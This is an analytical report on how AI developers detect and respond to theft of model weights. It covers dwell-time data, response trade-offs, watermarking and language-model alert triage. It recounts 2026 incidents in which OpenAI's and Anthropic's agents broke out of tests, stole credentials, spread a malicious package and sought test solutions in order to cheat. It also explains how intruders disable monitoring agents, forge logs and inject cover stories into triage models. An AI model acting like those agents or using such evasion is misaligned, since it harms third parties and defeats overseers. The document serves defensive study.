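| Cases | Median dwell time | Daily chance of discovery | 1-day theft | 12.5-day theft | 200-day theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos, all | 3 days | 21% | 79% | 6% | Practically never |
| Mandiant, all | 14 days | 4.8% | 95% | 54% | 0.005% |
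| Mandiant, espionage | 122 days | 0.57% | 99.4% | 93% | 32% |

The last row is the relevant one for an AI developer worried about foreign intelligence services, and it is probably too optimistic because undiscovered intrusions don't appear in the data. Mandiant also found an average dwell time of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that intruders install on network equipment that can't run a security agent. However, dwell time starts when the intruder gets in, so it includes the time spent finding the weights.

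Many organisations learn of an intrusion from someone else. The victim found the first evidence in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases, an outside party reported it in 34 per cent, and the attackers announced themselves in 14 per cent.

Defenders also tend to discover a theft too late to stop the copying. In Sophos' cases, attackers took data about 79 hours after the attack began and just under two hours before anyone detected it. In those two hours, a ten-gigabit connection could carry the developer's two-terabyte checkpoint four times. About 79 per cent of these data thefts took place outside business hours.

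Some attackers leave much less time. In the fastest cases in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which is based on more than 750 incidents, data left 72 minutes after the break-in. The evidence was often in the logs at the time, but spread across several disconnected places. Mandiant found that when one criminal group breaks in on behalf of another, the second group has access after a median of 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. If a team leaves minor malware alarms until the next morning, a more serious attacker may therefore have had access all night.

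### Responses and the cost of a false alarm

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm wastes effort when most are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before acting. Waiting is risky when two terabytes can leave in 27 minutes, so a developer needs some responses that involve little enough effort or disruption to use at once, even if 99 alarms in 100 are false.

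Blocking outbound traffic is the quickest way to stop a copy in progress, and a gateway can do it automatically. If the alarm is false, blocking one new destination delays a backup or a dataset transfer, but blocking a whole site cuts off its customers. Slowing the transfer is often better. At 10 Mbit/s, a two-terabyte checkpoint takes more than 18 days to leave, so an analyst has time to phone the owner, and a legitimate transfer is slowed only until someone answers.

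Revoking credentials stops the intruder from requesting more files. Changing a password may not be enough, because an open session can continue and a temporary cloud credential normally works until it expires. On AWS, the defender can add an explicit denial, which overrides any permission. If the alarm is false, an engineer loses a few minutes logging in again, so revoking an engineer's credentials can be automatic. A training job that loses its credential can't save its next checkpoint, so a person should usually decide whether to revoke it.

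Isolating a machine cuts it off from everything except the security team's console. Losing one of 1,000 inference servers hardly affects customers, so this can run automatically too. Isolating a training machine stops the whole run, because the other machines have to wait for its results. If the run saves a checkpoint every 12 hours, each stop loses six hours of work on average, and one false alarm a day would waste about a quarter of the training time. Automatic isolation also needs a limit, perhaps ten servers an hour, because otherwise an intruder could take down the service by setting off alarms on purpose.

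Rotating keys means replacing every key and password that the intruder could have read. Programs that still use the old ones then fail, so a false alarm can cause outages in places nobody expected. A person should plan the change, except for keys that the system already replaces on a schedule. Rotation should also wait until the intruder is off the affected machines, or they will read the new keys too. Rotation doesn't protect an encrypted backup that the intruder has already copied, because the old key still opens that copy.

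Preserving evidence should begin at the same time as the first block, before anyone restarts a machine and erases its memory. A system can automatically copy the relevant logs elsewhere and take a snapshot of the machine. If the alarm is false, these copies take up some storage. A snapshot of an inference server's memory may also contain the model's weights and customers' prompts, so it needs as much protection as the server.

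According to Mandiant, a company that can't establish what intruders took may have to assume the worst and disclose it. Copying logs to a central store protects them from deletion, but the company also has to keep them long enough. Ninety days of logs, a common standard, would not show how a typical BRICKSTORM intruder got in. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours.

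### Tracing a stolen copy

If the theft succeeds, a forensic watermark may show where the copy came from. Brown and colleagues hide their 128-bit record of time and place by changing many weights very slightly. Each change has a size of

```
6σ / √R
```

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights changed. With a million weights, each change is 0.6 per cent of the standard deviation, far too small to stand out. The owner knows which weights changed and in which direction, and adds up the differences. Over so many weights, the ordinary variation mostly cancels out and the mark remains.

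An error-correcting code repairs bits that come out wrong. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the bits were wrong, and the researchers could still recover the whole record. They tested one layer of one model. Heavy compression, which replaces every weight with an approximation, might damage the mark more than training does.

A thief who steals differently marked copies from two servers could compare them to find the altered weights. The marks also complicate file checks, because each copy has its own hash and the registry has to list them all. The developer needs the stolen weights to read the mark, so the mark doesn't help against a thief who keeps them private. A false alarm creates no extra work, since the developer adds the mark automatically in advance and reads it only if a suspected copy turns up.

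### Language models that sort alarms

Security teams increasingly use language models for triage, the first decision about whether to close an alarm or pass it to an analyst. A model in Canale's tests took between 0.9 and 6 seconds per alarm, which is fast enough. The risk is that it closes an alarm about a real incident and nobody looks at that alarm again.

Early results were encouraging. In 2025, *CORTEX* reported that several cooperating models produced substantially fewer false positives than a single model. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on 100 network alarms, half of them real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 attacks and dismissed 46 of the 50 false alarms. On a second set, with five attacks among 35 alarms, it caught four attacks and dismissed 27 of the 30 false alarms. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, correctly classified 75 per cent of the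 first set and 51 per cent of the second.

These sets contain far more attacks than real work does. If the imaginary developer gets 1,000 false alarms a day, dismissing 92 per cent of them still leaves 80 for the analysts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts also make mistakes, catching 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks and rejecting 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. It treats a missed attack as worse than a false alarm, which wastes time but does no direct harm. That is fair for a single alarm, but hundreds of false alarms delay the response to a real attack.

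*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task in which the model had to search for the evidence itself. The researchers replayed four days of logs from a simulated attack and gave a language model 1,247 alarms to investigate, of which the attack had caused 225. They organised the model's work in five common ways. Every version missed at least 40 per cent of the attack alarms, and the worst missed 70 per cent.

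Searches that found nothing were a large part of the problem. After an empty search, four of the five versions dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alarms, even though the model may only have searched in the wrong place. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. One version corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then split the work between separate agents. One plans the investigation and reaches a verdict, another runs the searches, a third argues against the verdict, and a fourth decides. Closing an alarm requires stronger evidence than passing it on. This version missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alarms and, judging by its scores, passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

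However, two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms and none of the harmless ones. Forwarding every alarm from those two rules would have missed 2.2 per cent of the attack alarms and raised no false alarms. Nearly all the attack alarms were for scanning, and none involved stolen data. The test is good evidence that the new design beats the other five on the same alarms, but weak evidence that it would catch someone copying model weights.

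Canale's simulation, which does include such thefts, gave worse results. A language model removed 90 per cent of the false alarms it examined, but also dismissed 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks. Extra training could make this worse. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts. The model dismissed 36 per cent of alarms about unfamiliar kinds of attack before this training, and between 43 and 86 per cent after it, across six runs.

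Attackers can also pass text to the triage model through the logs, because it reads the names they choose for files, jobs and programs. An intruder might call a job "approved-migration-security-informed". Canale told the model to treat every field as untrusted, but cover stories like this still made it dismiss more real attacks. A defender can check such a claim against the approval system, which the intruder hopefully can't edit, instead of letting the model judge how convincing it sounds.

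Canale got better results by limiting when the model could close an alarm. A fixed rule sends the most suspicious alarms straight to analysts, and the model can close one of the others only if it is at least 90 per cent confident. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, the whole system found 61 per cent of attacks and raised 5.8 false alarms a day. The fixed rule sent four-fifths of the detected attacks to analysts. The model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it, but it closed four in a second round of simulations.

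The system did much worse on kinds of attack that Canale had kept out of the tuning, finding only 17 per cent of them. A developer whose weights have never been stolen has no real thefts to tune on, so it would have to rely on staged ones, which may not resemble a real theft.

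## What recorded incidents show about detection

Only real incidents show whether anyone acts on an alarm, because staged thefts can test only the alarm itself. For a few incidents from 2022 to 2026, the public record includes enough dates to work out how long detection took. In three of them, people copied or leaked files they already had permission to use. In the rest, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task on their own) broke into computer systems during tests by the agents' developers.

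The agents in these incidents collected credentials, moved from one system to another and copied private files. These are many of the steps an outsider would take to break in and steal a leading model's weights, though none of the incidents was such a theft.

| Case | First harmful act | Noticed | Who noticed | From what | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | May 2022 | Late December 2023, after 19 months | Google | News of his start-up, then his network history | More than 500 confidential files |
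| LLaMA, Meta | Early March 2023 | Almost at once | Users of a web forum | A public download link | The full weights |
| A Mistral model | Late January 2024 | Within days | Users of a model-sharing site | The model's answers | A compressed copy of the weights |
| OpenAI's agents on an internal server | 26 June 2026 | Partly on 27 June, fully on 5 July | OpenAI | A network alert, then an outage | Administrator control of the server |
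| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July, after about two days | Hugging Face | Several security signals together | Credentials, source code, test solutions |
| The same attack, traced to its source | 11 July 2026 | 20 July, after nine days | OpenAI | An alert about something else, then matching credentials | As above |
| Anthropic's agents at three organisations | April 2026 | 24 July, after 12 to 16 weeks | Anthropic | Old test transcripts | Credentials, access to several hundred database rows |

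### People who already had access

According to an indictment that US prosecutors filed in March 2024, Google software engineer Linwei Ding began uploading confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022, and a year later he had uploaded more than 500. His case closely resembles that of the hypothetical engineer who copies weights to a personal account with the same cloud provider, except that Ding took hardware and software trade secrets, not weights.

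Google caught one upload quickly. On 2 December 2023 Ding sent more files to a second personal account, and within a week a company investigator asked him about them. He said he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the 500 files he had uploaded earlier only after 29 December, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It then searched his network history, which already contained records of those uploads.

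By December 2023 it was too late to prevent the loss, since the last of the 500 uploads was seven months old. But the investigator knew that Ding had made a suspicious upload, and a search of his history would have found the earlier ones three weeks sooner. An alert about one copy is therefore a reason to look for others. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

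The two leaks of weights were much easier to notice. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. In early March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the model, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta could at best use its download records to list suspects, because the copying took place on other people's machines.

In January 2024 someone uploaded a model to a public site without explanation, and users soon remarked that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. He said the copy was watermarked, which may have helped to identify the customer, though he didn't say so.

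Detection was quick in both the Meta and Mistral cases because the leaker published the weights. Neither case is evidence that the company would have noticed a private copy.

### How the victim noticed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Hugging Face concluded in its timeline, quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, which they had inferred the site might hold.

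According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. The two events were about 58 hours apart, and most of that time fell on a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. This is the best real example so far of signal correlation, the method XDR relies on. It is also a success for language-model triage, which did poorly in Canale's simulation.

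Hugging Face's fuller timeline, published on 27 July, is less flattering. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze, says that several tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or correlated them in time. The two accounts are consistent if the correlation happened late, after the agents had already taken most of what they were targeting. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that each of the early probes fell below the threshold for escalation.

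The delay was more damaging because the attack moved quickly. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, including 7,677 on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds that day. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Defenders had at least one earlier chance to catch the agents. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, checked what access they gave and passed them on to other agents. A decoy credential in the same dataset would probably have raised an alarm about 19 hours before the first secrets leaked. SANS recommends decoys after this attack because agents can't easily tell a fake credential from a real one.

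### What the records could and couldn't establish

Hugging Face could not have reconstructed the attack so fully from its own logs alone. The agents had been working from a rented machine outside both companies. During the response, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that machine and matched them with the platform's records. Other victims can't count on being able to recover an intruder's logs.

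The company's logs contained much of the outgoing traffic, but the agents had encoded it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs revealed only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest once they worked out the encoding. They also had to discard misleading material. SANS describes logs full of the agents' running commentary and of test code that looked like malware.

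Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for this work, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A developer planning to use a language model to investigate a theft should test it on real attack records beforehand. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen credentials out of another company's stored prompts.

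Ordinary records helped establish what had not happened. Network flow logs ruled out bulk copying of an internal database, and the published software packages still had the expected hashes. Hugging Face could therefore report that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. OpenAI's account also lists four private code repositories and credentials for several other services.

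The incident does not show whether a limit on outbound data would work, because the stolen files were small compared with model weights. One dataset was 731 MB, which takes about six seconds to send over a one-gigabit link.

### Warnings at the source

OpenAI had more and earlier warning than Hugging Face did. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report describes warning signs that were missed or not acted on. The report describes four occasions when staff saw something wrong.

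| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent exchanging messages with others through an internal server, and forbidden internet access | An internal team observed it; the report describes no response |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An outage, then signs that someone had taken control of the server | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
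| 19 July | Unusual requests from the server's identities | OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours |

The alert of 27 June was correct, and it came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders correctly worked out that agents in a test were using the server to leave messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't explain that advice, but one likely reason is that a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so knowing the cause made the alert seem harmless. The training job that moves to another region seems harmless to an analyst for the same reason. Once somebody has an approved reason for odd behaviour, they may not check whether it goes beyond what was approved.

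On 5 July the responders acted firmly, but with incomplete information. A team had seen the agents' messages in May, and the June responders had also seen them, yet the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about them or grasp their significance. OpenAI had combined its logs well enough to investigate the server, but had not brought together what different groups of employees knew. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July the agents were on the internet again, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

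The alert that exposed the attack concerned separate activity inside OpenAI on 19 July, six days after the agents had left Hugging Face's systems. Two days earlier, on 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

Comparing the two companies' records linked the attack on Hugging Face to one of OpenAI's models. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account, so it might eventually have made the connection itself. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, until then, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which model they ran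 on. Neither company could see the whole attack in its own telemetry, however well it correlated its records.

Even in the quick response of 19 July, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An intruder might be able to use those credentials to interfere with the next alert. The agents also solved their assigned test problem three minutes before the shutdown began.

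Finding every copy of the model took longer still. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads of the model family by 23 July, but on 29 July it discovered another version still running with little traffic. A developer that can't list its own running models within a week would also struggle to tell whether an extra copy of the weights exists.

OpenAI's agents also reached the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. The company learned of this only in August, at least six weeks later. It was much faster in September, when it stopped a training run within days of an agent reaching an outside system on the 20th.

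### A search through old transcripts

Anthropic had the records of its incidents for up to four months before searching them. After OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, it began to search its past tests for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an outside partner's environment, which Anthropic and the partner wrongly believed had no internet connection.

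In the most serious incident, four runs attacked the same company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry, and it ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further into the company's systems. In the third, the agent scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application, and it stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

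Anthropic started the search on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The long delay therefore came almost entirely from not looking sooner. In the four runs against one company, the model had even written in its reasoning that the system was real.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling often misses events this rare. A random 10 per cent sample of the runs would have had a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance. Anthropic hasn't published the share it sampled.

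Searching everything also has a base-rate problem. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a detector that found all six runs would also flag about 141 harmless ones, so only 4 per cent of its flags would be correct. This is tolerable in a one-off review, where a few people can read 147 transcripts, but would be much less so if each flag stopped a test.

Two of the three affected organisations could be reached by the time Anthropic published its account, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package after about an hour, but no one traced it to Anthropic as a result. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a further case from its own testing, in which a Claude model that had deliberately been given internet access took unauthorised actions online.

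This kind of review requires records. ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, cites a different incident involving a permissions bypass, in which Anthropic could not confirm its account because no monitoring record existed. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

### What the developers changed

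OpenAI and Anthropic had both put their monitoring where they expected trouble. OpenAI had concentrated on its internal coding agents and paid less attention to research workloads. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its internal security and had temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to help. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Storm-0501's victim had a similar gap because some of its servers had no security agent.

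OpenAI is extending shared monitoring of identities, networks and control systems across its research environments. It is also adding decoys and putting sensors on individual machines. Its largest change is to have automated monitors read the models' reasoning traces along with their actions. It aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

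According to OpenAI, this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the attack, and it gave no false-positive rate. It also received a valid alert in June and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule may therefore matter more than the new monitors, because it requires whoever wants to continue to justify doing so. The rule will be disruptive if false alarms are common. Ten severe alerts a day could take five hours to investigate, and each unresolved one would stop somebody's work.

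Anthropic built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the block doesn't depend on someone responding to the alert. Anthropic also asks outside testers to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end any test that goes beyond its agreed scope. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default, and most of this change was made before the July disclosures.

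Even with better detection, people still have to judge the alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer. This resembles OpenAI's decision of 27 June. Testing beforehand did not make up for missing alarms either. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it has since added tests for it.

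Not all of these methods would help against someone stealing weights. Developers can read a model's reasoning because they run the model, but a human thief leaves no such text on their servers, and neither does an outside attacker's AI agent, which reasons elsewhere. Blocking outbound traffic, monitoring identities and planting decoys would work against either kind of intruder.

### The incidents that are missing

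Any table of detected incidents leaves out undetected ones, so it makes detection look better than it is, by an unknown amount. If Anthropic hadn't searched its transcripts, two victims in Anthropic's cases would apparently still be unaware of the break-ins, and those incidents would be missing from the table.

Of the three organisations attacked by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents whose response is known in this much detail, Hugging Face noticed the attack and the two reached by Anthropic's agents did not. Three cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate, and one in three could be too high or too low. It could be too high because a spy would try harder to avoid detection than these agents did. It could be too low because a leading AI developer probably watches its systems more closely than the two companies that Anthropic's agents happened to reach.

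These incidents also came to light in a way that a real theft wouldn't, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running the attacker and could search its records. A foreign intelligence service may keep equally good records, but it won't search them to help the victim. The victim would then depend on its own logs, an outside tip, or the stolen model appearing in public.

The delays in the table are also biased towards quick discoveries in recent cases, because slower discoveries have not happened yet. A copy made in April 2026 and hidden for as long as Ding's would not be discovered until November 2027. The two-day and nine-day delays therefore do not show that detection has improved since Ding.

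Weight thefts are even easier to miss than distillation campaigns, because a thief who has copied the weights never needs to come back. The table lists no weight theft by an outsider, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. The evidence would be stronger if developers published how often their own staged thefts succeeded without being detected.

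## Where monitoring fails, and the case for isolating the model

Some thefts would succeed even if a company kept every log, joined the records correctly and answered every alarm. The thief might break no rules, or might control the machine that writes the log. Both weaknesses have partial remedies, most of which restrict access rather than detect more.

### Insiders who stay within their permissions

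An engineer who loads the weights every day leaves the usual log entries even when she is copying the weights for somebody else. Monitoring may still catch the copy as it leaves, but not if her work gives her a legitimate way to send out large files. Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads but didn't search for them until later.

Requiring a second person's approval helps more than closer monitoring does. If each of Nevo's fifty hypothetical employees has a 2 per cent chance of being willing to steal the weights, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is willing, but only a 26 per cent chance that at least two are. Those two would also have to find each other without approaching an honest colleague. The benefit disappears if approvers agree to requests without reading them.

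The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues suggests enforcing the two-person rule with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. It also bans interactive coding on the machines that can read the weights. Engineers submit programs for testing and signing, and the machines run only those that have passed both steps. Without a command line on these machines, engineers have far fewer ways to copy the weights, but even a small bug fix has to wait for approval.

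The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. People at the highest level repeat the screening every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can.

### Attackers who change the logs or stop the monitoring

An intruder with administrator rights can try to stop the endpoint agent, commonly by installing an old driver that has a valid signature and a known flaw. The flaw gives the intruder kernel privileges, which are enough to shut the agent down. The security team's console then shows that the machine has stopped reporting, which also happens when someone closes a laptop. Servers rarely stop reporting for harmless reasons, so a server that stops reporting but still sends network traffic should raise an alarm.

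An intruder can also edit the log. One defence is to give each entry a hash that depends on the entry before it:

```
hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n - 1))
```

Here H is the hash function. Changing or deleting entry 500 alters every later hash. If a separate machine stores the latest hash once a minute, the intruder can rewrite at most about a minute of history without leaving a mismatch. However, the chain only protects entries from before the takeover, because an intruder who controls the machine can then add false entries with valid hashes. The defender then needs records from another source, such as a network switch.

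### The monitoring system as a risk

XDR creates a risk of its own because it needs broad access. Its agents can typically read files, run commands and disconnect machines across the company, and its central store holds login records, file names and sometimes customer prompts. An intruder who takes over the console can see how the network is laid out and control it.

In the SolarWinds attack, hackers used one such tool to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies used to manage their networks. The hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into SolarWinds' build system and added a backdoor to Orion updates. SolarWinds signed these updates and began distributing them in March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The malware waited up to two weeks before it contacted its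 controllers, and it disguised its traffic as Orion's own.

The security company FireEye uncovered the attack in December 2020, after it noticed that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account. By then, the backdoored updates had been circulating for about nine months. Checking their signatures wouldn't have revealed the backdoor, because the signatures were genuine.

A monitoring tool can also cause serious damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its agent for Windows. The update made the agent try to read a 21st value from a list of 20. Because the agent ran in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million devices. Many had to be repaired by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands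 of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

This risk leads some operators to leave agents off their GPU machines. Twenty technicians would need almost 17 hours to repair 2,000 machines at ten minutes per machine.

A developer can reduce both risks by trying each update on a few machines first and by requiring two people to approve any command sent to every machine. It can also monitor the network with optical splitters, which copy the light in a cable to a separate machine and can't send anything back. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only the minimum necessary software on machines that hold the weights. Under that rule, a monitoring agent is justified only if its benefit outweighs the extra opening it gives an attacker.

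### Access below the operating system

An endpoint agent depends on the operating system for most of what it records. Other software runs beneath the operating system, including the firmware that starts the machine and, in a rented cloud, the hypervisor that divides one machine between customers. Someone who controls either may be able to read the model's weights from memory while the agent reports nothing unusual.

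Remote attestation can detect some of this tampering. It lets a chip prove to another machine which software it started with:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip that nobody can read out.
2. At startup, the chip calculates a hash of each piece of firmware before running it.
3. The chip signs the hashes with a key that it keeps in protected storage.
4. A separate machine checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list. It releases the key to the weights only if they match.

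The weights then stay encrypted until they are inside a chip that has passed the check. The SL5 draft would also let the AI chip itself block the rest of the server from reading its memory. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current products don't fully achieve this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection.

An attacker who controls the server might also leak data by running approved operations in an unusual order, even though each operation is harmless alone. The draft suggests having the chip check the order, or combining operations into larger blocks that engineers have verified as a whole, but it leaves open whether either idea is feasible. New protections have to go into a chip before its design is final, so a developer that wants them in 2029 must ask the manufacturer before then.

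### Cloud staff and the limits of Anthropic's standard

The cloud provider's staff can reach the physical machines, which the customer's logs don't cover. Anthropic's May 2025 standard excluded some of the people who could exploit this kind of access, including the targeted state attackers and "sophisticated insiders" mentioned earlier. These insiders have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard also excluded about ten non-state groups with resources similar to a state's.

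Anthropic had just broadened its exclusion of insiders. Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's published change history. Anthropic called the change minor, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under the new standard.

Anthropic left out the most capable outsiders because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. This reason is weaker for insiders, who could sell a copy of the model to a group that would gain a lot from it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes capable states and sophisticated insiders among the threats to data centres that train leading models.

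*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post from November 2025, argues that the company's promise to protect against corporate espionage teams must cover such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. One reply agreed that partner employees with physical access to the machines are in scope unless they have authorised access to the weights. Its author believed that Anthropic was well protected against them, but said this was only an impression.

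The disagreement depends partly on what "access to systems" means. If a data centre manager who can walk up to a server has such access, the manager is a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic did not promise to stop them. If not, the company has to withstand someone who can open the machine. Thiergart and colleagues give the critics some technical support, reporting that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for. Such an attack may still be unlikely, because a provider caught stealing a customer's model would risk its cloud business, and its own controls might catch an employee who tried.

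*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic's older approach as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which stricter safeguards against theft applied once a model passed a certain level of ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is instead organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular risk reports, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix.

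Anthropic's security goals are now in its roadmap. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi objects that the company now promises only to make a good argument for each release, and judges those arguments itself. A roadmap is easier to update than a fixed standard, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

### Taking the hardware away

A two-terabyte checkpoint fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum, so someone can carry it out without triggering any network monitor. The storage system will probably record that a drive has disappeared, but a stolen drive may look like a failed one unless someone checks the slot. In a data centre with 10,000 drives and a failure rate of 1 per cent a year, about two drives fail every week.

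Encrypting the drives is the most useful defence, as long as the key isn't kept in the same server. Large storage systems also spread each file over many drives, so a single drive may hold only a fragment. The copy on an inference server's local disk is a better target.

Encryption can't protect the weights while the chip is using them. The SL5 draft therefore requires chips that detect tampering and may erase their contents in response. It also requires two people in the secure area at all times and entrances with two interlocking doors. After an alarm, guards have five minutes to respond if sensitive material is in the open. A thief can pull out a drive in seconds, so the doors are probably more useful than the guards' speed.

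Computers also leak information about their work through faint radio signals. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced model might alter these signals to communicate secretly. For machines that process the most sensitive models, they specify shielded racks that weaken the signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Some of a developer's most valuable secrets are much smaller than its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), studies the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who stole an idea that produced one such halving could save roughly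 eight months of work.

A person can sometimes pass on such an idea in a brief conversation or a few lines of code, which is far too little for a limit on outbound data to stop. Someone can also read the code off a colleague's screen, which leaves no record of the theft.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal these insights, in nine categories. The experts they consulted rated the use of human sources, and other risks outside computer security, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Employees can also leak ideas by accident, in a conference talk or over dinner, and XDR has no record of what they say there.

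Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the information so that few people know all of it. Suppose 200 researchers can read everything, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking what they know. The chance of at least one leak is 87 per cent, and any leak could reveal everything. If the company splits its secrets among ten separate groups of 20, the chance that some group leaks is still 87 per cent, but the chance that a particular secret gets out is 18 per cent.

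Compartmentalisation stops researchers who don't know about each other's work from combining their ideas. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the group that later wrote the SL5 draft, argued in the conference talk *Security* that compartmentalisation as strict as the US government's would slow AI companies too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect major burdens at their two highest levels of protection, including restrictions on travel and communication. They think the first three levels are practical now, and that a company can protect its weights more strictly than its ideas.

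### Privacy of staff and customers

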